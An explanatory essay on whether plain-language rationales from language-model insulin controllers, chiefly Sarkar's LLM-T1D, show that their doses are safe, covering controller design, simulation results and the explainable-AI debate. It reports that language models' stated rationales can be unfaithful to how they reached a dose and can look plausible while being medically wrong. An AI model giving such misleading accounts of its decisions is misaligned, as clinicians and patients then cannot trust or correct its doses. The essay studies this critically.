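# Does a natural-language rationale make a medical AI controller safe to trust?

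## What is a medical controller, and what does it mean for one to explain itself?

A medical controller is a system that repeatedly reads a patient's state and sets or recommends a dose of treatment. The best-known kind manages blood glucose in type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the pancreas makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take glucose out of the blood. People with the disease must take insulin every day, in amounts that depend on food, exercise, illness and sleep. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, nerves and blood vessels over the years. Too much causes low glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to a seizure or coma when severe.

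Most controllers output only a number. Researchers have recently begun building some on language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. These controllers can add a rationale, a reason in ordinary English such as "glucose is climbing and little insulin is still active, so give one unit." How much the rationale should count in judging whether the doses are safe depends on a few distinctions that people don't usually make when they talk about "explaining."

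### Once round the insulin loop

An automated insulin system consists of a glucose sensor, a pump, and an algorithm that links them. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Catena Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work together. The sensor sends the algorithm a reading about every five minutes, or some 288 times a day. After each reading, the algorithm predicts where glucose is heading, usually 30 to 60 minutes ahead, and adjusts the pump by changing the slow background flow (basal insulin) or adding a small extra dose (a bolus). All but one of the current systems still need the user to enter the carbohydrates in each meal, and the exception needs at least a rough announcement that a meal is coming.

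What makes the job hard is that insulin is slow. A dose goes on lowering glucose for several hours, so most of its effect arrives after the controller has made dozens of further decisions. The controller therefore keeps a running estimate of *insulin on board*, the insulin that has gone in but has not finished acting. It also needs the patient's *insulin sensitivity factor*, which is how far one unit lowers that patient's glucose, in mg/dL. With those two numbers and a target, a simple correction dose is

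units to give = (glucose − target) ÷ insulin sensitivity factor − insulin on board

Take a patient at 220 mg/dL with a target of 120 and a sensitivity factor of 50. Glucose is 100 too high, which calls for 2 units. But if 1.5 units from an earlier dose are still at work, they will take off 75 by themselves, and the right correction is half a unit. A controller that forgot them would give the full 2 units. That leaves 3.5 units acting, and the sum ends at 220 − 175 = 45 mg/dL, a dangerous low. (Real controllers also allow for food that is still digesting. The sum above leaves it out.)

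This mistake is called insulin stacking, and language models make it easily when they aren't told about earlier doses. *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia* (Healey, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used simulated questions from people caring for a diabetic child with a high glucose reading. When the question gave no insulin history, the share of answers that advised an immediate correction without an adequate warning about insulin on board ranged from 34.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for the ChatGPT chat interface. When the question mentioned a recent dose or meal, this failure was very rare. The study tested chatbots rather than controllers, but any insulin controller must also account for insulin on board.

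The usual score for glucose control is *time in range*, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. It doesn't distinguish an hour at 190 from an hour at 45, so careful studies report time below 70 separately. *DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study of insulin dosing by language models, uses a narrower range of roughly 72 to 144 mg/dL, so its percentages are lower than they would be with the usual range.

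### Who approves the dose

In a *closed loop*, the pump delivers the controller's doses without a person approving each one. If the controller writes a rationale for a dose at 3 a.m., while the patient is asleep, nobody reads it before the insulin goes in, and possibly nobody ever does. The rationale is then a log entry, useful for finding out afterwards what went wrong.

Sepsis treatment offers a contrast. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection injures its own organs, and blood pressure can collapse. Doctors give fluid into a vein to fill the circulation, and vasopressors, which are drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too much fluid can flood the lungs, and too much vasopressor can deprive the fingers or the gut of blood. An advisory controller would read blood pressure, urine output and blood tests and recommend, for example, less fluid and more vasopressor. A doctor who has just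 listened to the patient's chest, and so knows things the controller does not, can read the rationale and then accept, change or ignore the advice before any dose is given. Li and colleagues hope to use their approach in intensive care, among other places, and cite research on learned treatment policies there going back to 2018.

Some hospital insulin advice already works this way. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a system, used at Zhongshan Hospital from December 2022, that shows clinicians a recommended dose. Clinicians can click to see the ten items that its explanation method ranks as most important.

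MODI, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who inject insulin, is a middle case. It sends dose changes straight to the patient, and no clinician reviews each one, according to DreaMed Diabetes' announcement, *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI* (2026). The loop is not closed, because a person still injects the insulin, but the patient is the only one left to catch a bad dose.

### How a controller arrives at a number

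A PID controller (the letters stand for proportional, integral, derivative) works from the error *e*, the gap between the reading and the target. Its dose is a weighted sum of the gap now, the gap that has piled up over time, and the speed at which the gap is changing:

dose = K₁ · e + K₂ · (sum of past e) + K₃ · (rate of change of e)

The controller is little more than the three weights, which engineers tune. The 2026 review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* points out that because the controller is so simple, it responds only after glucose has changed, so it reacts late to a meal.

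Model-predictive control uses a mathematical model of the patient. At each step, the controller searches for the dosing plan predicted to keep glucose closest to target, with limits or penalties to guard against low glucose. It delivers only the first step of that plan, then takes a new reading and plans again.

In reinforcement learning, the controller learns how to dose instead of following a hand-written rule. It tries doses, usually on simulated patients, and receives a reward that depends on how glucose changes afterward. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* explains that over many trials the controller settles on a strategy that collects as much reward as possible. The strategy is typically stored in a neural network, a very large set of fitted numbers that a doctor cannot read as reasons.

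A language model receives the patient's state as text and writes text back, one fragment at a time. Ordinary software then extracts the dose. Because the model reads text, it can use information that a conventional controller has no input for, such as a message saying that dinner is cancelled, but it is slow and expensive to run. In driving and other machine control, according to the survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), engineers consistently use the language model as a planner or supervisor above a conventional controller, which still runs the fast control loop.

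The controllers people wear in late 2026 are the conventional kind. Galeano and colleagues list model-predictive control in CamAPS FX, Omnipod 5, DBLG1 and Control-IQ, PID in the MiniMed 780G, and fuzzy logic (rules whose conditions can be partly true) in MD-Logic.

Learned controllers have reached small trials. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports one on 16 patients, with no comparison group. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched for randomised trials up to 24 July 2026 and found seven. Two of these tested neural networks trained to imitate the outputs of an existing model-predictive algorithm, a method called *distillation*. One network learned from about 4.5 million simulated days and, on identical inputs, differed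 from the original algorithm by an average of only 0.031 units of insulin an hour.

Rodrigues and colleagues cover seven trials and describe none in which a language model sets the dose. The closest tested a voice assistant that talked adults with type 2 diabetes through their insulin adjustments, but the doses came from titration rules that clinicians had approved. I know of no test of a language-model controller on patients elsewhere, though one may exist. The published work consists of simulations and proposals. *VentAgent* (2026) proposes a language-model agent for closed-loop control of ventilators. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) presents LLM-T1D, an insulin controller tested on virtual patients. Li and colleagues tested five language models on simulated tasks. The best scored 73.5 out of 100, compared with 71.2 for OpenAPS, an open-source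 closed-loop algorithm, and the other four scored below OpenAPS.

One authorised product could be mistaken for a controller run by a language model. In June 2026 the company UpDoc (2026) announced the first medical software with "patient-facing large language models" to win clearance from the FDA, the American regulator of drugs and devices. The app gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the clinician sets the treatment plan and software computes each instruction from it. Any later modification must keep the "deterministic insulin dosing logic", so that the same inputs always give the same dose. The language model handles the conversation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

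That shifts the danger but doesn't remove it. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, argues that the concern in such a design is whether the model extracts the right facts from what the patient says. A correct formula still gives a wrong dose if the model enters 190 when the patient said 119.

### Where the rationale comes from

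Two rationales can read identically and have quite different histories.

A language model may write out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it gives a dose. The model generates each piece of text based on everything before it, so the reasoning can influence the dose. But the model might have given the same dose without it.

The text can also come after the dose, as a *post-hoc explanation*. Such an explanation cannot have caused the decision. It may still be accurate, but nothing in the process guarantees that. Sarkar has the model generate dose and reason together, as one "action-rationale sequence". If the dose comes first in that sequence, the reason is post-hoc, even though both appear on screen at the same time.

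The third source is a template, which requires no language model. Ordinary software fills the blanks in a fixed sentence with the controller's own variables, such as "Glucose 220, target 120, 1.5 units still active, giving 0.5." If the dose formula used those same variables, the sentence cannot contradict the calculation, but it can leave things out. For example, a template with no blank for the maximum-dose limit will omit that limit even when it determines the dose.

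### Faithful, plausible, correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, two properties that people tend to merge when they call an explanation good. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri et al., 2025) applies this distinction to medicine. On the definition it takes from Jacovi and Goldberg, a rationale is *faithful* if it accurately describes the causal steps inside the model that led to its decision. A rationale is *plausible* if it convinces its reader, which it can do even if it is unfaithful or the model was wrong. Medicine also needs a third term, *medically correct*, for a rationale whose statements about the patient and about physiology are true and support the dose.

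Suppose a controller gives 2 units to the earlier patient, who is at 220 with 1.5 units on board, and writes, "Glucose is 100 above target and one unit lowers it by 50, so two units will correct it." If this is exactly how it reached the dose, the rationale is faithful. It is also plausible to anyone who doesn't ask about earlier insulin. But it is medically wrong because it ignores the 1.5 units on board, which will lower the patient's glucose by a further 75, to 45.

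A second controller gives the same patient half a unit, "because 1.5 units are still active". That is correct, and an endocrinologist would agree. But if this model learned from its training data to give half a unit at every reading near 220, however much insulin is active, then the rationale is unfaithful, and nobody could tell from this one dose. The harm comes on another evening, when 3 units are active and will bring glucose down to 70 on their own. The right dose is then zero, but the controller gives its usual half unit, and the predicted glucose is again 45.

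An explanation can also be faithful and correct but implausible. A model-predictive controller could print its forecast and the cost function it minimised. That would accurately describe what determined the dose, but most patients would learn nothing from it.

In actual runs, we can't stipulate what the model was really doing. In one simulated case from Li and colleagues, an adolescent girl's infusion site, the point where insulin enters the body, began to leak, and only 15% of the insulin got through. The language model repeatedly attributed the weak response to unreported food or changing insulin needs. These rationales were plausible but medically incorrect. The model did change the infusion set once, nearly 13 hours after the leak began, and delivery recovered. The leak returned on each of the next two days, and the model kept adding insulin without changing the set again. We can't tell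 from the published account of the run whether the model's rationales were faithful.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the user's attitude, roughly a readiness to allow the dose to be given. The system is trustworthy if it doses safely in the situations it will encounter, including unusual ones. Trust can change without any change in trustworthiness, and vice versa.

Studies often record how many recommendations people accept, which is close to measuring trust. Rodrigues and colleagues review one trial in which doctors adopted 98.9% of an insulin system's recommendations. In another, patients accepted 78.7% of the meal doses from an adaptive calculator and 93.5% of those from an ordinary one, although time in range did not differ significantly between the two. We can't tell from acceptance rates alone whether the doses should have been accepted, because doctors could accept nearly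 99% of recommendations either because the advice was excellent or because they had stopped checking it.

A rationale affects trust directly, because people read it and find it convincing or not. It bears on trustworthiness only indirectly at best, through whether it is faithful and correct. Sarkar separates the two. Sarkar argues for LLM-T1D on the grounds that patients and doctors find it hard to trust a black box, and offers plain-language reasons as the remedy. But Sarkar does not treat those reasons as evidence of safety, and puts a *safety layer* between the model and the pump. This layer consists of fixed rules outside the model that can reduce or block a dose regardless of the model's rationale.

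## How is a controller that explains its insulin doses built, and how well did it do?

LLM-T1D is a language model trained to copy the insulin doses of an "expert" program, which treats virtual patients and outputs only numbers. The model is trained to write each dose as text and give a reason for it. Sarkar's single-author paper, dated July 2026, reports only simulations.

### From the expert to the pump

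The expert is a neural network that Sarkar trains with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the network's strategy. Sarkar adds two training phases from an earlier insulin controller called G2P2C.

*G2P2C* (Hettiarachchi, Malagutti and colleagues, 2024) describes how such an expert learns. The network's only inputs are recent glucose readings and recent insulin doses. Every five minutes it sets a pump rate and receives a score. The penalty is 15 points for a reading of 39 mg/dL or lower and at most 1 point for any other reading. Each virtual patient gets a separate network, which trains for 800,000 steps, or about seven and a half years of decisions. In two extra training phases, the network learns to predict the next glucose reading, then uses its predictions to try out doses over the coming half hour and shifts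 towards those with the best predicted results. The network learns to dose well, but it never produces a sentence, or anything that could be turned into one without adding information.

Sarkar then collects the expert's decisions, and a program called the Textualization Engine rewrites them as structured text. One example in the slides for the 2025 workshop version, *Explainable Insulin Pump Control with LLMs for Type 1 Diabetes* (Sarkar, 2025), lists a glucose of 235 mg/dL, a trend of "rising slowly" and 120 minutes since the last meal. Sarkar uses this text to train two open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with about 8 billion parameters, to imitate the expert. The workshop abstract, *Explainable Insulin Pump Control with LLM Controllers for Type 1 Diabetes*, identifies the training method as LoRA, which keeps a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small added set.

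In use, the controller runs through four steps:

x = T(s)

y = the text that the model writes after reading x

dose = D(y)

u = S(dose, s)

Here s is the patient's state in numbers, and T turns it into the text x. The model's reply y contains both a dose and a rationale. D is ordinary software that extracts the dose from y. S is the safety layer, which compares that dose with the patient's state and outputs u, the amount the pump delivers.

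Imitation of this kind normally uses the standard training loss for language models. At each point in the example text, the model assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right fragment, added up over the whole text. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training reduces this total. The loss does not include glucose, so the model learns to match the text and doses well only to the extent that the doses in the text were good. The loss also doesn't measure the size of a dosing error, so writing "15" where the example has "1.5" is treated as a text error of one character, even though it is a tenfold overdose.

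The safety layer doesn't use the rationale, so persuasive text can't get a forbidden dose past the rules. But if the model writes that it is delivering 1.5 units and the layer cuts the dose to zero, that sentence becomes false unless a further step rewrites it. As noted earlier, Sarkar doesn't offer the text as evidence of safety.

### Where the reasons come from

A diagram in the 2025 slides shows the expert supplying "{states, actions}", meaning situations and doses. The description beside it says the Textualization Engine translates the expert's "Thoughts", but the data contain no thoughts to translate. According to the slides, the student makes the same decisions as the expert, and because it is a language model "it can also explain its reasoning".

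The reasons must therefore come from somewhere other than the expert. Llama and Qwen had already learned from a great deal of general text before Sarkar fine-tuned them, so they can write fluently about high glucose after lunch without any help from an insulin controller. If the fine-tuning examples also contained written reasons, a person or another program wrote those. Either way, the expert contributed nothing to the wording, so the rationale cannot be a report of why the expert would give 1.5 units. Similarly, someone who learned chess by copying a grandmaster's moves might write excellent commentary on them without knowing the grandmaster's reasons.

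Meals make the gap easy to see. LLM-T1D's sample rationales repeatedly mention "your recent meal", and its sample inputs list the minutes since the patient last ate. The network that Hettiarachchi and colleagues built never learns that a meal has taken place. It only sees glucose climbing. If Sarkar's expert has the same inputs as theirs, the meal was not among its reasons for any dose. (It is also unclear how the language model knows when the patient ate, since Sarkar says that the controller needs no meal announcements.)

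The rationale might still describe how the student produces its dose, because the student is a language model, a separate system with its own internal process. But imitation training rewards the right dose and words that look right, without checking that the words describe that process.

Sarkar's plans for a real pump would separate the dose from its rationale even further. Models of 8 billion parameters are too large for a pump, so a compressed model would set the dose, while the explanations "could run asynchronously" on a phone or similar device. The patient would then read text about a dose that a separate process had already chosen.

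### The scores

Sarkar tested the controllers on the UVA/Padova simulator, a mathematical model of type 1 diabetes that the FDA accepted in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of certain insulin treatments. The test covered 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual adolescents, with 100 random 24-hour scenarios for each. Every virtual patient ate 180 grams of carbohydrate a day at varying times, and the learned controllers received no meal announcements.

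Sarkar argues that these thousands of simulated days give far more statistical power than a small human trial. They give a precise estimate of how well the controller handles random meals, but simulating a hundred days for the same virtual adult doesn't add any patients. Sarkar also says that real use would add complications such as exercise, illness, sensor dropout and changing insulin sensitivity.

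The table shows time in range and failures. A run fails if glucose falls to about 40 mg/dL or rises to about 600, and either level can be fatal. The last row is the full G2P2C controller, from Hettiarachchi and colleagues.

| Controller | Told about meals? | Adults: time in range | Adults: failures | Adolescents: time in range | Adolescents: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-T1D (Llama) | No | 73.5% | 1.60% | 64.3% | 1.48% |
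| Expert, as Sarkar reports it | No | 69.1% | 2.79% | 63.7% | 4.93% |
| Conventional baseline | Yes | 69.8% | 0.35% | 70.2% | 0.00% |
| G2P2C | No | 72.7% | 1.62% | 64.3% | 1.48% |

The conventional baseline is a steady background flow plus a dose at each meal, and the simulation includes the mistakes people make in counting carbohydrates. Its rules fit on a line:

meal dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − 140) ÷ insulin sensitivity factor

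The second term applies only when glucose is above 150 mg/dL and the patient has not eaten in the previous three hours. Under this scheme, someone who uses 36 units of insulin a day has a sensitivity factor of 50, and one unit covers about 14 grams of carbohydrate. If that person's glucose is 220 mg/dL before a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, the dose is 4.3 + 1.6 = 5.9 units. The controller outputs no explanation, but anyone can check its doses with a calculator.

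At face value, the explaining controller failed less often than its teacher but, among adults, about four and a half times as often as the baseline. The baseline had an advantage because it received notice of each meal 20 minutes in advance, so we can't tell from this comparison whether explaining helps or hurts. The results do show that a controller can give readable reasons and achieve a better time in range than the baseline, yet fail more often.

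Hettiarachchi and colleagues count failures as a share of 24-hour simulations. If Sarkar does the same, a failure rate of 1.60% means about one failure every 63 days, or nearly six a year for each wearer. The baseline's 0.35% means about one every 286 days. These conversions are rough because each simulated day starts afresh, while a real day begins with insulin left over from the night before. A daily failure rate of 1.60% would be far too high for an event that can kill, even though it looks small beside a time in range of 73.5%.

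The baseline and expert figures in Sarkar's comparison match, to the last digit, those that Hettiarachchi and colleagues published two years earlier. Reusing published results is normal, but the earlier tests used three fixed meals at fixed times, whereas Sarkar describes random meals. The language model therefore seems to have been tested under different conditions from the controllers it is compared with. Its test was probably harder, which could have made its results look worse.

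The adolescent row is a bigger problem, because LLM-T1D's figures there are identical to G2P2C's, including the average time in range (64.33%), its spread (13.18), the failure rate and two further risk scores. Two different controllers are unlikely to match on all of these. The failure rate also doesn't fit Sarkar's design. Ten adolescents with 100 runs each make 1,000 runs, and 1.48% of 1,000 is 14.8, which isn't a whole number of runs. Hettiarachchi and colleagues ran 15,000, and 1.48% of that is exactly 222. The simplest explanation is that the earlier paper's row was copied into Sarkar's table by mistake. Until someone explains the match, LLM-T1D has no usable result for adolescents.

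**Did the student beat its teacher?** For the adults, the answer depends on which teacher Sarkar used. The 2026 paper describes the expert as PPO with the two G2P2C phases added, but the figures listed for it are those of plain PPO. If the teacher had both phases, the fair comparison is with the last row of the table, where the student's advantage in failures shrinks from 1.19 percentage points to 0.02. A failure rate of 1.60% in 1,000 runs is 16 failures, which is consistent with a true rate of roughly 0.9% to 2.6%. The workshop abstract had claimed that the model "matches or surpasses" the expert, and "matches" looks about right.

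Sarkar suggests that the failure rate is lower because turning doses into text smooths away the expert's most extreme ones. That may be right, but the controller also has a safety layer, a set of fixed rules that hold back insulin when glucose is low, and these would reduce failures whatever model chose the doses. To separate the two effects, Sarkar would have to run the expert behind the same safety layer, or the language model without it. The results include neither test, nor how often the safety layer changed a dose. The lower failure rate would be mostly due to the rules if they changed one dose in five, but mostly due to the model if they changed one in a thousand.

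Sarkar also claims "strict formal safety verification against hallucinations" in the abstract. Formal verification usually means a mathematical proof that a program stays within stated limits for every permitted input. Sarkar reports simulation scores and a human review, but no such proof. One could well prove that a fixed rule never allows more than some maximum dose, but that wouldn't show whether a smaller dose is right for the patient, and it wouldn't cover the rationale.

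### What the human reviewers judged

Sarkar ran the models on 100 random scenarios and had people judge the explanations. They found over 90% factually consistent with the sensor data and in line with good practice in teaching patients about diabetes. This matters because explanations that regularly got the glucose reading wrong would be useless even as a log.

Consistency with the data is an easy test to pass, however. Suppose the state includes a glucose of 220 and 0.8 units of insulin still active. Any explanation that repeats those numbers and draws a reasonable conclusion will pass, whether or not the model used them to choose the dose. To find out whether it did, the reviewers would have needed to see what happened to the dose when the 0.8 changed, but they saw only finished explanations. The review also doesn't measure whether the explanations would help a reader catch a bad dose.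 Testing that would require including bad doses with equally fluent explanations.

Up to nine of the hundred explanations fell short. These may have been the most informative, but Sarkar doesn't say whether the doses given with them were also wrong. If they were, a bad explanation would be a useful warning sign; if not, an explanation can be bad even when its dose is fine. The account of the review also omits how many people took part and how far they agreed. The 2025 slides describe the explanations as "Clinician-Verified" and quote one clinician's praise for the device as "a proactive health partner", which is an opinion about the product, not a check on any dose.

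A comparison with the same model trained to give doses without a rationale is also missing, though it would have been easy to run. Without it, we can't tell whether producing a rationale makes the dosing better, worse or no different. *Are Large Language Models Dynamic Treatment Planners?* (2025) does ask whether prompting a model to write a chain of thought improves its insulin dosing in simulation.

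### Other controllers built on language models

In *Bridging Clinical Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning in Automated Insulin Delivery*, presented in July 2026, Lops, Ramdan and colleagues ran one of the comparisons that Sarkar lacks. They tested a PPO controller with and without advice from a small language model, using the same safety layer both times. The language model outputs a dose without giving a reason. When PPO is uncertain about its own choice, the language model's dose gets 60% of the weight in the delivered dose. Across ten virtual adults, time in range rose from 71.8% to 86.0% with the advice, and time below 70 mg/dL fell from 5.3% to 2.4%.

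The language model may have added nothing to this apparent success. Lops and colleagues generated its training doses with a formula, 0.05 × (glucose − 100), plus random noise. At 220 mg/dL the formula gives 6 units, however much insulin is already active. For the patient in the earlier example, who had 1.5 units on board, the right correction was half a unit. The limits around the adviser keep such advice in check, but the adviser itself is an imitation of a linear formula. No controller in the study used the formula alone in place of the adviser, so the results don't show whether the language model improved on it.

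The comparison has other weaknesses. The PPO controller trained for only 7,680 steps, about a hundredth of what Hettiarachchi and colleagues used, which makes it easy to improve on. The version with the adviser also gave more insulin, 56.9 units a day against 49.6, and Lops and colleagues say this may account for part of the gain. Time below 70, the measure that matters most, rose from 0.3% to 11.3% for one virtual adult.

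Li and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach to Sarkar, using language models with no special training and no expert to imitate. At each decision, the model reviews recent readings, active insulin and its own notes on the patient, then chooses an action, explains why, and sets when to check again. Because the same model chooses the action and explains it, the reasons it gives could be the real ones.

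In one simulated case, a nine-year-old girl's sensor read too high while her true glucose was falling. The model requested a fingerstick, which showed 50 mg/dL when the sensor had shown about 94, and gave her sugar. The next day the sensor read about 91. The model referred back to the earlier error and requested another fingerstick, which showed 51. Over the three days, she spent 3.5% of the time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 11.0% under OpenAPS, the conventional algorithm. The model's stated reason was a claim about the sensor that a fingerstick could test, and the model tested it both times. In the case of the leaking infusion site described earlier, the model did not test for a leak again when the trouble returned.

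The models also depend heavily on what people tell them. In a separate test with a leaking infusion site, a model making hourly decisions scored 55 out of 100 when it had only device data and its own records, and 98 when it also received meal details and written reports of what was going on. The gap is large, though it comes from a single simulated patient and one run per setting. The ability to use information people provide in writing may be a better reason to include a language model in the controller than the ability to write explanations.

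Li and colleagues also tested a version in which a conventional controller ran underneath the language model, making frequent small adjustments between the model's decisions. In three cases the combination scored 85, 83 and 75, while the conventional controller alone scored 72, 79 and 68. According to *Large Language Models in the Loop*, such a system stays stable only if the conventional controller is stable by itself and the language model's errors stay within a limit. How far the system can then drift depends on that limit and on the time between the model's decisions. Nothing about a language model guarantees such a limit, so engineers have to impose one from outside.

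There is less research outside diabetes. *VentAgent*, the proposal for ventilators, splits the work among several expert roles, and names hallucination and poor control over timing as the main obstacles to using language models this way. In anaesthesia, *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to adjust several drugs at once, but it has no language model and so produces no rationale to judge.

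## Why does an explanation not show that a decision is safe?

Sarkar's reviewers approved more than 90% of LLM-T1D's explanations, yet 1.60% of the runs with virtual adults ended at a glucose level that can kill. These figures can both be right because the reviewers judged explanations of single decisions, while a run's outcome depends on a day of decisions.

Put precisely, safety is a claim about every situation that the patient and the controller can reach together. A situation here means everything that affects what happens next: the true glucose, the insulin on board, the food still digesting, the condition of the sensor and the tubing, and whatever the controller has stored. Call one such situation x, and the whole reachable set R. Faults belong in R, since sensors drift and tubes leak in ordinary use. The two claims then look like this:

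safe controller: for every x in R, the doses that follow keep glucose out of danger

true rationale: in this one x, the controller gave this dose for this reason

(No real device meets the safety claim without exception, so engineers settle for a failure rate below some agreed small figure. That changes the sums but not the logic.)

A controller's decisions partly determine which situations it has to handle later. One that gives slightly too much insulin every afternoon causes low blood sugar in the evenings that a better controller would never have to handle.

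A true explanation of one decision tells us about other decisions only if the reason it gives is a rule that the controller always follows. For example, "No insulin, because glucose is below 80 and this controller never doses below 80" would also apply on other nights. But then the evidence of safety is the rule, and someone has to confirm that the controller follows it.

Reading more rationales only slowly improves a reviewer's chance of finding a bad decision. A controller that decides every five minutes makes about 18,000 decisions in 63 days. Suppose it fails once in that time because of the 60 decisions it made in the preceding five hours. Those are about one in 300 of the total, so a reviewer who reads the rationales for 100 random decisions has a 72% chance of seeing none of them.

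### Five ways a good reason can come with a bad dose

Take the same patient as before, whose glucose falls by 50 for each unit of insulin and whose target is 120.

The rationale can be wrong about how the controller reached its decision. "Half a unit, because 1.5 units are still active" is false if the controller gives half a unit at a glucose reading of 220 however much insulin is active. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from the American courts, which use a program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the program's scores and, because that model used race, concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race itself, only factors that correlate with it, such as age and criminal history. An explanation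 can therefore match a model's outputs and still name a factor that the model never used. Researchers have also found cases where the reasons a language model gave for its answer were not the real ones.

A rationale can also be faithful to a bad reason. "Two units, because it is one o'clock" could accurately describe how a controller that has learned when this patient eats lunch chose the dose, but that dose is dangerous on a day she skips lunch. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, describes a real case. A model sorted brain scans by whether they contained a tumour, and a tool called ReX marked the part of each scan that had led to the answer. ReX marked the tumour in one scan and the eyeball in another, although the model's answer was correct both times. The explanation exposed a fault that the model's accuracy had hidden.

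A controller can give a good reason for a wrong dose. "Glucose is high and little insulin is active, so a small correction is due" reads just as well with a dose of 15 units as with 1.5. *Beyond Explainability* (Hackstadt, 2026) describes how IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended a chemotherapy drug for a patient whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, although doctors use that drug only when it has. Watson cited a study showing that the drug works, but the study could be sound without supporting the drug's use in this patient.

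A controller can give a reasonable explanation for every insulin dose and still give a dangerous total. For example, it might explain a dose of 0.3 units by saying that glucose is still above target and the dose can lower it by only 15 mg/dL. That is reasonable for a single dose, but twelve such doses in an hour add up to 3.6 units, enough to take a patient from 220 mg/dL to 40. A limit of one unit per dose would not prevent this, because each dose is under the limit.

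Finally, sound reasoning can start from a wrong sensor reading. The arithmetic in "Glucose 220, nothing active, so two units" is correct, but if the true glucose is 130, that dose takes the patient to 30. Reviewers who compare the text with the sensor data, as Sarkar's did, would approve this rationale.

More faithful rationales would fix only the misreporting of the controller's reasoning. A perfectly faithful rationale can still accompany a decision made unsafe by a learned shortcut, a numerical error, a slow build-up of insulin or a broken sensor.

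### A safe controller that explains nothing

Safety doesn't require an explanation, either. Imagine a sealed box that can add insulin on top of the patient's usual background flow, with two fixed rules on its output. The box adds nothing when glucose is below 150, and the extra insulin on board never exceeds one unit. The worst case for this patient is then

lowest glucose = 150 − (1 × 50) = 100 mg/dL

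This holds whatever is in the box. It could be a neural network, a language model that writes nonsense, or a random-number generator.

The calculation assumes that the background insulin flow is correct, the sensor is accurate, and the patient's insulin sensitivity doesn't change. If exercise doubled the sensitivity factor to 100, the lowest glucose would be 50, and the designer would have to raise the cutoff or lower the cap. But engineers can list and test these assumptions without relying on a rationale.

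The box would be a poor treatment because it allows so little extra insulin at once that the patient's blood sugar would stay too high for hours after a large meal. Real controllers have to do much better, and the commercial ones do so without giving reasons. The conventional baseline in Sarkar's comparison also gave no reasons, and it failed less often than LLM-T1D, though it had advance notice of meals.

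### Trials or reasons

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known medical argument against relying on explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). According to Cinà, Röber and colleagues in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), the argument is that explanations can help people study a model in general but not judge a single case. Users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for the patient in front of them, so they fall back on intuition.

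*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) gives the example of a heat map, which colours the areas of a lung scan that mattered most to the model but doesn't show what the model detected there. The doctor has to infer that, and she probably assumes it was whatever she would have looked for herself.

Ghassemi and colleagues instead want thorough testing in many populations and evidence that patients do better. They still see a use for explanations. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

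Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection to explaining single cases applies mostly to images, because a pixel, unlike a glucose value, means nothing by itself. The objection is therefore weaker for insulin dosing, where a reader doesn't have to guess what "1.5 units still active" means. She still has to trust that the model used that figure to choose the dose, and the clear wording may make her more willing to trust this.

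In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue that post-hoc explanations in general give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how a black-box model works. They mainly criticize explanations that come from a second, simpler algorithm, which developers fit to the black-box model's outputs.

A language model's rationale, unlike a second algorithm's explanation, may come from the same model that chooses the dose, but the criticism still applies. Developers can at least measure how often a second algorithm agrees with the original. Rudin points out that an explanation model with 90% agreement is wrong 10% of the time, which for an insulin pump would mean wrong explanations for about 29 decisions a day. Free text has no measured agreement rate unless someone runs separate tests.

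Explanations might still be useful after something has gone wrong. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, argue that explanations are crucial to dividing legal responsibility between the doctor or hospital and the manufacturer. Babic and colleagues are sceptical, because a post-hoc reason can obscure the source of a mistake. Suppose a pump gives too much insulin and the logged reason is "your recent meal", as in LLM-T1D's sample rationales. An investigator would start with the meal records, which would be the wrong place to look if the controller had responded only to rising glucose.

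Holm attributes another argument to Ghassemi and colleagues and to London's 2019 paper on accuracy and explainability in medical AI. Doctors routinely prescribe drugs whose mechanism is still unknown after decades of research, because randomised trials have shown that the drugs work. (Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane didn't work out how it relieves pain until 1971.) On this view, doctors should also accept a black-box system if the evidence for it is equally good.

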